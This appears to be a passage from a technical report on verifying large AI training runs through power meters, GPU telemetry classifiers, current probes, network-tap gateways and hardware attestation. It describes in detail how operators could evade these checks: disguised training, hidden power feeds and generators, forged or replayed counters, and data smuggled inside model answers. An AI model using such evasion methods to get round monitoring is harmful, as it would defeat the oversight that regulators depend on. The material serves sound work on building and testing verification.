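**Chip.** With a meter at the chip, the inspector no longer has to subtract the power used by processors or cooling. How easily a meter fits depends on the accelerator's physical form. The H200 that Kimpson tested is an add-in card with its own supply cable, but most large training servers use modules that plug directly into a shared board and have no cable to clamp. Enskat and Wiesner note that external meters are more accurate than on-board sensors but need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

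Even a meter at the chip records some power that has little to do with current work. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 with no declared work running and put its overhead at 59.8 to 101 watts. That 41-watt range is about a tenth of the chip's maximum draw. The 5% tolerance they allowed for the sensor accounts for only 8 watts of it, and the rest comes from real differences between idle states, such as whether the chip is still hot from a heavy program.

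### From energy to operations

To estimate computation from energy, an inspector multiplies by the chip's efficiency:

operations = energy × operations per joule

Take an H100-class chip that draws 700 watts and peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose the training run achieves 35% of that peak. It performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹¹ for every joule, so each operation costs 2 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). A run of 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold, then takes

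10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹¹) = 2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 56 GWh.

Over 90 days, that is an average of 26 MW for about 37,000 chips. A meter at the grid connection would record more because it also measures the power used by servers and cooling. If these bring the total to 1.25 kW per chip, a round figure for illustration, the meter would record an average of 46 MW and a total of 99 GWh for the same run.

The result depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, has a nominal power of 1,000 watts and a peak of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second.

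| | H100-class chip | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 35% of peak | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Energy per operation | 2.0 picojoules | 1.3 picojoules |
| Chip energy for 10²⁶ operations | 56 GWh | 35 GWh |
| Average chip power over 90 days | 26 MW | 16 MW |
| Number of chips | 37,000 | 16,000 |

An inspector who mistook a hall of B200s for H100s would count about 10²⁶ operations when 1.6 × 10²⁶ had taken place. The measurement therefore depends on the chip inventory and the published peak. Baker and colleagues consider the possibility that a chip's maker colludes with the operator, and suggest checking what the chips can do by comparing them with known reference chips or scanning their circuits.

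### Why a better meter would hardly help

The 35% in this calculation is an assumption, and it matters far more than the meter. Suppose the inspectorate measures 56 GWh at the chips. If they achieved 25% of peak, they performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is legal under the Californian threshold without further duties. At 50%, they performed 1.4 × 10²⁶. A meter error of 0.2% moves the estimate by about 2 × 10²³ in either direction, so the uncertainty about efficiency is roughly 180 times as wide. (This holds the power at 700 watts in both cases. A chip that does less arithmetic usually draws somewhat less, which would narrow the range a little.)

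Measurements by Kimpson and colleagues support the same conclusion. An A100 running only 16-bit matrix multiplication used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so 10²⁶ operations would take 31 to 61 GWh. Across all the number formats they tried, the range was 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, or 22 to 540 GWh for 10²⁶ operations.

Most of that wider range comes from the number format, which changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88, with zeros using the least energy. The location of the data changed it by a factor of only 1.04, although the researchers expect location to matter more in programs that use memory heavily. They couldn't vary the voltage and estimated its effect at a factor of about 1.5. Nobody would choose to train a large model at 19.5 picojoules per operation, so the high end of the range matters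 mainly because an operator could use it to explain away the power drawn by hidden work. The energy figures come from the A100's own counter and have yet to be confirmed with a meter outside the chip.

Hidden work can also use less energy per operation than an average suggests. Kimpson and colleagues added extra multiplications to a chip that was already partly busy and found that, in 16-bit arithmetic, each one raised total energy use by 0.77 picojoules. Dividing total energy by total operations gave about 1.16 picojoules, because that average includes power the chip would have drawn anyway. If an inspector finds 1 GWh that the declared work doesn't account for, the average implies 3.1 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, while the lower figure implies 4.7 × 10²⁴, about 50% more.

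In the version of compute accounting that starts from power, Baker and colleagues let the efficiency at each moment depend on other measurements, such as temperature and the number of active chips:

operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt

Some researchers think it may be feasible to keep the error small for any given workload, but the inspector has to know the workload first. Power alone may yield only a list of possibilities, such as one count for training and another for serving users. The operator then accounts for the chip by proving one of them.

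Baker and colleagues give an example of how an operator could exploit such a list. One server can do 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B in a given time, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims the 100-operation option on both servers but runs the 200-operation option on both, which hides half the work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting a claimed assignment only if no other division of the same work between the servers could have produced more. Honest operators don't always assign work efficiently, so a strict version of the rule would also raise false alarms.

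Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear how closely power use matches even how busy a chip is. Spending money on a more accurate meter seems less worthwhile than learning which chips the site has and what programs they run.

### Electricity that doesn't come from the grid

All of these calculations assume that the inspectorate has measured all the energy. For a whole site, the balance is

energy used = grid supply + on-site generation − exports − increase in stored energy

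and a meter at the grid connection measures only the exchange with the grid.

On-site generation used to mean diesel generators for emergencies. In *Power First*, Vincent (2026) reports from an industry summit that it is becoming permanent infrastructure for AI developers. The main reason is the wait for a grid connection, which can reach seven years in parts of Virginia. In *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the data firm Cleanview, Thomas identifies 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power. Their combined capacity is about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned US data-center capacity. In March, Buntz (2026), in *White House wins pledge from tech firms*, cited an earlier edition of the count, which had 46 sites and 56 GW.

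Only about 2 GW of the 90 GW was running in mid-2026, at four projects, and about 60% consists of announcements or early plans. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF also counted about 2 GW of on-site gas power in operation worldwide, with 114 GW planned. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) cites a lower figure from analysts at Enverus, who expect on-site generation to serve 22.5 GW of new US data-center demand from 2026 to 2030, which is still about 36% of the expected additions.

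The 2 GW already running is concentrated at sites an inspectorate would care about most. Thomas puts 1,498 MW of it at Colossus 1 and 2, the xAI data centers near Memphis, and 360 MW at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI. If a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations draws 46 MW, as assumed earlier, the Colossus turbines alone could power about 30 such runs at once. A meter on a site's grid connection would record only the part of the turbines' output that flowed out to the grid.

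Meta's planned 366 MW plant in El Paso will serve only the data center for the first five years, without a connection to the grid, so a grid meter would not record its output. The plant will have 813 generators of 450 kW each, and an inspectorate could meter each one or measure at the points where their output combines. Buntz reports that in March 2026 seven companies pledged at the White House to "build, bring, or purchase" new generation for their data centers. The choice between building and purchasing matters to an inspectorate because power from a distant plant still arrives through the grid meter.

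Batteries distort the timing of power use recorded at the grid connection more than they distort the total energy. S&P Global (2026) lists smoothing AI loads among the main uses of batteries at data centers, so an honest operator may well have one that flattens the power pattern at the grid connection. A meter between the battery and the chips would still record the pattern. The effect on total energy is small because a 100 MWh battery that starts a 90-day period full and ends it empty supplies only 0.05% of what a steady 100 MW site uses in that time.

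### Checking the wiring

An operator could hide a large load without tampering with a meter by running a cable around it. A hidden 5 MW feed is 5% of a 100 MW site, or 25 times the permitted error of a class 0.2 meter. At 1.25 kW per chip, it could power 4,000 H100-class accelerators, which would reach the European threshold in under three months at 35% of peak. The feed could come from a neighboring building, a branch upstream of the meter, or a rack's second supply if the inspectorate measured only the first.

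Baker and colleagues say that inspections may have to establish that a data center has no hidden power cables or unmetered backup generators. To do this, inspectors would compare the site's electrical drawings with the cables, transformers and switchgear they find, and follow each supply from its source to the racks. One visit before the meter is installed would not be enough, because generators can be brought in later. Thomas describes generators that arrive on trailers and begin producing power while the permanent plant is still being built. xAI used mobile units to start its first cluster in Memphis about four months after site work began.

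Hidden generation leaves other traces. Running a 5 MW load on diesel for 90 days takes roughly 2.7 million liters of fuel, or about one large tanker truck a day. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical infrastructure and heat output. Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat, so undeclared chips increase the cooling a site needs. Such estimates are probably too rough to reveal a 2% discrepancy, but they might reveal one of 25%.

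Inspectors who rely on meters at the grid connection have to find every other source of power, such as a turbine or battery. A meter on a rack or chip records consumption whatever the power source, so inspectors instead have to find every accelerator to make sure it is metered.

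## Telling training from inference with each kind of data

Even a complete set of meters would record only electricity use. To tell whether the 10,000 chips in the example were training a model or serving users, an inspector needs a feature of the data that differs between the two. Researchers have found several such features in telemetry and supply current, and their tests give some idea of how often an inspector relying on them would be wrong.

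### What training adds to inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each step of training starts with a forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of tokens through the model to predict the token that follows each one. The backward pass then goes through the model in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error. At the end of the step, a part of the program called the optimizer uses these results to update the parameters. Inference consists only of forward passes.

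The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so for each token

training arithmetic ≈ 1 (forward) + 2 (backward) = 3 × inference arithmetic.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that energy use puts a physical limit on hiding training. An operator can move the energy use around or train less, but training on a given amount of text always takes about three times the energy of running inference on it. They are right, but this helps only an inspector who also has a reliable token count, which a power meter doesn't provide. A chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens does about the same arithmetic as one that trains.

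The parameter update is easier to recognize, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The optimizer reads and rewrites a great many parameters but does little arithmetic on each, so they expect the speed of the memory to limit it. The arithmetic units then have less to do, and the result is a brief dip in power. (Strictly, they recorded a current that fluctuated less, since they used a Rogowski coil.)

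During inference, the chip first reads the user's prompt in a phase called prefill, then generates the answer token by token in a phase called decode.

| Phase | Where it occurs | What mostly limits its speed | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Training and inference | Arithmetic | High and fairly steady |
| Backward pass | Training | Arithmetic | High and fairly steady |
| Parameter update | Training | Memory | Brief dip |
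| Exchange of results between chips | Mainly large training runs | Network | Drop, about once a second |
| Prefill | Inference | Arithmetic | Much like a training forward pass |
| Decode | Inference | Memory | Lower than prefill, and irregular when many requests overlap |

Prefill is the hardest kind of inference to tell from training, because it is a forward pass over many tokens at once. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training AI work, mostly prefill and image recognition, and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training. They therefore stopped using fixed ratios and looked at how the readings change over time.

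### A classifier for telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the server. Reading the counters did not measurably slow the work. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

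Software cut the readings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each, such as average power, the spread of the utilization readings and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer, then labeled each window. The version the researchers propose for use first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. The second stage doesn't use absolute levels of power or memory, so that an operator can't mislead it just by holding a chip at levels typical of inference.

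The classifier labeled 98.2% of cases correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. No run contributed windows to both the data that built the classifier and the data that tested it. Classifiers built from eight GPU models and tested on the ninth were at least 99.4% accurate each time, apparently on undisguised work. Variety in the data mattered a great deal, since classifiers built from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

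The researchers developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds to test the classifier on disguises it had not seen. Some made the chip look less busy or imitated other software, and others mixed training with inference or spread it over several GPUs. For each family, the researchers built the classifier from the other 19 and tested it on the one left out. Average detection was 92.2% over all 20 families and 95.2% without the two white-box families, which the researchers designed around the workings of an earlier classifier after inspecting it. Detection was 43% for one white-box family and 87% for the other.

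These averages give each family equal weight, but an operator who wanted to hide a run would look for the disguise that worked best. Among the 18 ordinary families, the lowest detection rate was 59%. The 43% is an average over three variants, so one may have escaped more often. Once the researchers added examples of a disguise to the classifier's data, it caught that disguise every time. An inspectorate could improve its classifier in the same way, but only for disguises it had discovered or thought of.

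Training spread over several GPUs in one server was the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6% for all four multi-GPU disguises. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic on the direct links between GPUs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their data, since none of the nine counters measures those links. The result also comes from servers with at most eight GPUs, while a run near the legal thresholds would use thousands.

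All these figures assume that the counters are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that ensuring this would require hardware protections. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements that need no vendor counters, using shifts in timing and delays in memory access as signs that a GPU is busy.

A meter outside the computer also provided information that the counters lacked. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the plug read 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. During four kinds of disguised training, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the CPU busy. Legitimate jobs that prepare a lot of data would also widen the gap, so a large gap is only a reason to look closer.

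### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an inspectorate could do without the operator's counters. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, at the same research host that Kimpson used, and made five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. They recorded each of 17 openly available language models ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. They also recorded each of 25 other programs ten times, counting an idle chip as one program, for a total of 930 recordings.

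Their classifier is also a two-stage random forest. It uses 30 features that describe the signal's shape rather than its size. On models absent from its training data, it distinguished correctly between training, inference and other work 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Nearly all the signal lies below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers cut the sampling rate to about 38,000 samples a second. An inspectorate would therefore not need a laboratory digitizer for every chip.

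The researchers then recorded 680 training runs that they had rearranged in one of four ways to look more like inference. They built the classifier from the undisguised recordings plus three of the disguises and tested it on the one left out. It detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth changes only a small part of the model and hides those changes among ordinary inference. The classifier's detection rate for this disguise had a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 88%, so the true rate is quite uncertain.

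An extra rule raised detection of this disguise to at least 98%. It looks for a single dip in the signal, about 20 milliseconds long, with the low-frequency content typical of an update. A classifier that averages over the whole recording can easily miss an event that short. Telemetry would be even worse at finding it, because if a chip's power fell by two-thirds for 20 milliseconds, a one-second average would fall by little more than 1%.

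The researchers set the rule's threshold so that it relabeled none of their innocent recordings, so the absence of new false alarms in that set proves nothing. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false alarm rate by about 0.6 percentage points in one version of the test and 2.5 in another.

The two experiments used different disguises, models and chips, so they don't show that the probe beats telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average on unfamiliar disguises, but that is its accuracy over the whole collection of runs. Its accuracy on unfamiliar disguises is 92.2%.

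Disguising training reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%, compared with ordinary training of the same model. With the same losses, the earlier example of a 90-day run on 37,000 H100-class chips would need between 51,000 and 121,000 chips to finish on time, or between 125 and 293 days on the original chips. The disguise that was hardest to catch also restricts which parameters the operator can change, so it suits adjusting a finished model but is probably a poor way to train a large one from scratch.

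A few features of the setup limit what an inspectorate can take from these results:

- The probe passes only changing current, from 34 cycles a second upwards, so an inspectorate that also wanted to estimate how much computation took place would need an ordinary power meter as well.
- All the recordings come from one chip, again an add-in card and not the kind of module that most large training servers use.
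- The inference recordings contained no decode. The chip ran forward passes over blocks of text, as in prefill, at the same batch size as in training. A real chat service also generates answers token by token.

The signal can also reveal details of the model itself, which may make operators reluctant to accept such a fast probe.

### Retesting the classifiers on other recordings

Kimpson ran the two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own H200 recordings, which included both prefill and decode. The version built without disguised runs flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training, but it missed every window of a run in which training and inference shared the chip without pause. The version built with disguised runs caught that run and two similar ones, but it also flagged every prefill window as training.

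A service that spends much of its time reading long documents would therefore set off the stricter classifier almost constantly, and an operator could hide training from the less strict one. An inspector could not have known in advance from either classifier which failure to expect. The equipment may explain some of these failures, since Kimpson's recordings had a much lower sampling rate and no filter against high-frequency noise. An inspectorate would face such differences too, unless it used identical instruments everywhere.

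Kimpson's own method compares the current with recordings of the declared work, so it doesn't need to determine whether work is training. With complete recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of hidden training for every type of disguise he tried. On a separate test day, he hid 188 episodes of training inside inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The method detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

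An alarm from this method means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, and it flagged training runs that discarded every update and so changed no model. An alarm would be a reasonable trigger under an agreement that required operators to declare all their work, but if the agreement only limited training, many alarms would concern work it allows.

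The method also needs recordings of everything the operator declares. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Recordings from a single day also worked poorly on other days. With a short reference recorded on one day, the monitor flagged an average of 29% of decode windows from other days. Kimpson's declared work was one model with 168 million parameters, in three states. An operator that serves dozens of models to a changing mix of users would have far more to record, and nobody has tested how well the method works in that case.

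### One meter for a whole hall

Covering the whole hall would take 10,000 probes, so a sign of training that is still visible at the main panel would be much cheaper to monitor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step. Inference requests start and finish at irregular times, so their combined power draw should have no such steady rhythm.

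The rhythm of a real run drifts, because an overheated chip or a congested link can slow every step for minutes or hours. A test for one fixed frequency then fails. In the simulations, such a test caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm wandered moderately. The proposed method follows the drift. Software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

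score = (total signal strength along the path − total penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames.

A training run produces a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty, while any path connecting the scattered, irregular peaks of inference is penalized for its jumps. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, that disguise needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same model quality.

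The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second, which rules out billing data and the H100's default power reading.

All the data came from a simulation, and the researchers had to build their own model of inference power. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore depends on how well that model matches real serving. Other equipment can also produce a similar rhythm. For example, an A100's power-management circuit can oscillate on its own at a frequency inside the search range. A battery large enough to flatten the hall's load would remove the signal.

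### What false alarms would cost

Suppose that each of the 10,000 accelerators runs one innocent job, and the inspectorate applies the telemetry classifier to all of them. At the measured false-positive rate, it would flag

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 innocent jobs.

If ten hidden training jobs are added and the classifier catches 98.9% of them, about 10 of the 316 flags are correct, or 3%. If the operator disguises those jobs so that the classifier catches only 43% of them, about 4 of 310 flags are correct. An inspector who accused operators based on a flag alone would nearly always be wrong, even though the classifier is 98% accurate.

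The problem may be larger than that. Rahman and Tajdari describe the 3.06% as a result for "held-out runs", but a footnote gives the sample as 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. Their error rates are also consistent with each other only if about 54% of the cases were training, whereas 62% of the runs were. Both details suggest that the rate is per 30-second window, not per run. There are 2,880 windows in a day, so one accelerator that did no training would cause about 88 false flags a day, and the hall about 880,000.

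Nobody would act on a single window. Kimpson's rule of three flagged windows out of five would cut a 3.06% error rate to about 0.03% if errors were independent from window to window. They probably aren't, because a job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. One classifier, for example, flagged all of the prefill recordings. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones like these.

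Kimpson measured his monitor's false alarms in continuous use. It raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time, a rate equivalent to about 1,200 alarms an hour across 10,000 idle accelerators. It raised none during decode, but he tested it on less than half an hour of decode, so the result is compatible with up to 6.3 alarms an hour for each chip.

The hall meter raises fewer false alarms because there is only one meter. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate gives about three false alarms a day. The version that uses a whole day of data has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one every three years, if real halls behave like the simulation.

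An inspectorate can lower the rate of false flags by raising the threshold for a flag, but it will then miss more training. The experiments include too few non-training runs to show yet where the threshold should be. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent non-training runs, its true error rate on such runs could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. The telemetry study had 537 non-training runs. Even if its classifier had made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could have been as high as 0.56%, or 56 false flags in the hall.

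Kimpson compares a flag to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. With hundreds of flags, each inquiry has to be quick and cheap. Running a second classifier on the flagged jobs would help if its errors were unrelated to the first's, but a telemetry classifier and a current probe both respond to the chip's power draw, so they may well mistake the same jobs for training.

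### Network taps as another source

An inspector who follows up a flag needs evidence of what the job was. Network traffic can provide some, since an inference service has to receive prompts and return answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway with network taps on every connection between a data center and the outside world. A network tap is a device that copies or intercepts the data on a cable.

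The gateway hashes the data that passes through it, producing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator stores the data and only the hashes go to the inspectorate. Later the inspectorate picks some hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded output, without showing the data to the inspectors.

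The inspectorate doesn't need to check much. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and it checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much traffic the data center handles.

The gateway does not classify anything as training or inference. It is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work, such as a newly trained model, out of the building. Training whose results stay inside would leave no trace in the hashes. The design also assumes inspectors have made sure there is no other connection, a problem much like finding hidden power cables.

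Traffic records could, however, help supply the token count that the energy argument lacks. Suppose the declared prompts and answers account for a third of the arithmetic that the hall's energy use suggests. Either hidden training or inefficient serving would explain the gap, but the inspector would at least know its size.

To prevent an operator from smuggling data out inside permitted traffic, the gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender can choose freely, using random numbers that the operator and the inspectorate generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. The model's answers can still carry hidden data, because rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce exactly the same text and the check must tolerate some differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance allows about 0.1 bits of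 hidden data per token. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. The hall of 10,000 accelerators would need about 46 days at the same rate per chip. Making inference exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, and some systems already come close to exact reproducibility under fixed conditions.

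The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fiber, giving the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectorate, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* applies the same idea to taps inside the computing network and proposes keeping them simple by leaving complicated checks to a separate cluster. These taps could capture the data that chips exchange while they compute, which would be much more direct evidence of whether the chips are training.

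Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues note that existing network hardware already rewrites packets at 100 gigabits a second, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

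## How reported telemetry can be falsified and what would protect it

Rahman and Tajdari detected most disguised training because the counters they read were genuine. An operator who can falsify the counters doesn't need a disguise and can hide training without slowing it. Disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments.

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents GPUs and controls only the programs that run on them, so it can change what the chips do but not what the cloud provider records from the counters. A hardware operator owns the machines and controls all their software, including the software that reads the counters. An inspectorate that checks a whole data center has to plan for the hardware operator.

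### Where the readings could go wrong

| Link | Class of failure | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An altered measuring circuit gives wrong readings | Inspection of the board; a meter outside the chip |
| Firmware | Altered code on the accelerator reports values the sensor never produced | Attestation of the firmware |
| Driver and collecting software | Altered software replaces genuine values | A signature added inside the chip |
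| Network | Replay of an old, genuine recording | A fresh random number in each signed report |
| Operator's logs | Deleted, edited or invented entries | An early copy or hash; contradictions between counters |
| List of chips | Some accelerators never report | A physical count; identities that match the boards |

Altering sensors is laborious and leaves physical traces, because someone has to modify every board. The gain is also limited. If an altered circuit makes every power reading 40% too low, an energy-based estimate of operations falls too, but the pattern over time stays the same. This change would probably not mislead the stage of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier that separates training from inference, because that stage ignores absolute levels.

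Altered firmware could change the pattern too. The main defense is Secure Boot, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes along with its weaknesses. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware cryptographically signed by the manufacturer. Rollback protection also rejects outdated versions, so an operator can't return to one with a known flaw. Physical attacks can still make some devices accept unauthorized firmware.

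The driver and the collecting software are easier targets because they run on the operator's servers and one change can affect every chip in the hall. According to Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues, a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and even the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

Invented readings have to agree with one another. If the power log averages 400 watts over an hour, the energy counter should rise by 1.44 million joules in that hour, and the temperature should follow the power with a delay. A careless forgery would fail these checks, but software could probably generate readings that pass. A replayed recording passes because its values are real measurements from an earlier time. Sending the inspectorate a hash of each hour's log as the hour ends would at least keep the operator from revising the log later without detection.

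No check on the reported data can detect chips the operator leaves out, because the data it does report is accurate. Suppose an operator reports 9,500 of its 10,000 accelerators. If the other 500 are H100-class chips running at 35% of peak, they would reach the European threshold in about 22 months. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn of this kind of selective reporting in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. One remedy they discuss is to give each chip a cryptographic identity and have chips authenticate one another before they exchange data. An unregistered chip then couldn't join a cluster of registered ones, but unregistered chips could still form their own cluster, so inspectors would also have to search the building.

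### Three protections for the readings

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would justify their assumption that the counters are genuine.

The monitoring program needs a read path that the operator can't alter, for example from an isolated part of the GPU's firmware whose code the chip can attest. Without one, a request for the power reading may go through software that the operator has changed. NVML on today's servers has this weakness because it gets its values from the driver.

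The readings then need a signed channel to the inspectorate. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the inspectorate holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. To prevent replay, the inspectorate sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip signs the nonce together with the data:

signed report = signature over (chip identity, time, readings, nonce)

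A report from last month contains last month's nonce, so the inspectorate rejects it. The nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the inspectorate sent the nonce. If an operator could insert old readings before the chip signs, the signature would still be valid. The signed channel is therefore useful only together with the protected read path.

The monitoring software also has to be the version that the inspectorate approved. Rahman and Tajdari mention that an operator could substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference. They would have the server attest the program, its feature-extraction code and the classifier. An inspectorate could avoid much of this risk by running the classifier on its own computers, leaving only the collecting program on the operator's servers.

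Rahman and Tajdari built none of these protections. They describe what remains as a hardware security problem.

### What attestation covers today

Current GPUs already have part of what the three protections require. NVIDIA describes how attestation works in Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring GPUs:

1. A program on the server asks the GPU for evidence, a set of measurements that identify its firmware and configuration.
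2. The GPU signs the evidence using a certificate on the device. The certificate leads back to NVIDIA, the root of trust on which all the later checks depend.
3. The program sends the evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail.

Passing attestation means the GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware and settings. This procedure can't check power and utilization, because they change every second and have no reference value to match. Fleet Intelligence collects them separately, through a software agent on the server, and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA doesn't say in its description that the GPU signs these readings. If it doesn't, an operator could alter the agent or the driver and send false readings from a GPU that passes attestation.

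Monfared and colleagues similarly say that the H100's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts a customer's work, provides basic sealing of telemetry but doesn't guarantee a trustworthy account of how much the chip was used.

NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 and has since made it generally available as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners and operators of its data-center GPUs. Customers choose whether to install it. The agent's source code is public, and it can read a server's state but can't change its configuration. The dashboard also shows the physical location of GPUs, according to TechSpot. The service monitors GPUs of the H100's generation and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation, the integrity check, only for the newer two.

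The service's most useful feature for an inspectorate may be that the readings leave the building almost as soon as the agent takes them. If NVIDIA agreed to share them, an operator could not edit last month's record unnoticed and would have to falsify the data as it was produced. But NVIDIA designed the service to help customers run their own machines, so an operator can decline it or enroll only some of its servers.

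### Proposals for stronger hardware

The performance counters in today's chips help programmers find slow code, but users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues propose adding secure meters that users can't reset. These would count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips and tensor core use. A monotonic counter, which can only go up, would keep the total when the power is off. As with the energy counter, an inspector could subtract one reading from the next, so gaps in the operator's logs would matter much less.

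The total needs to survive a power cut. Flash memory holds its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, a power cut could erase the record of nearly an hour of work, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations on an H100-class chip at 35% of peak.

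Ideally, the measurements would be taken inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor where programs run out of reach of other software. Cloud customers already use such environments to keep their data from the provider. O'Gara and colleagues note that the physical security of these devices was not designed for an untrusted owner who can work on the hardware unsupervised. Monfared and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments.

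*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, in which each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. This chip would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, with access to all the data and instructions passing between them, and would sign statements about the accelerator's work. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number.

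If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system erases the private key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. It could also disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary only for promises about future work. Verifying past work only requires an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering. Permanent disabling makes false alarms expensive. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every 100 years, a hall of 10,000 would lose about 100 accelerators a year.

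Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware built into the chip or its board | Best security and access to data | Needs the chip maker and can't be added to existing chips |
| Hardware fitted to existing accelerators | Faster, and depends less on the chip maker | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| New firmware | Fast, and harder to replace than ordinary software | Needs a manufacturer's signature and is difficult for outsiders to audit |
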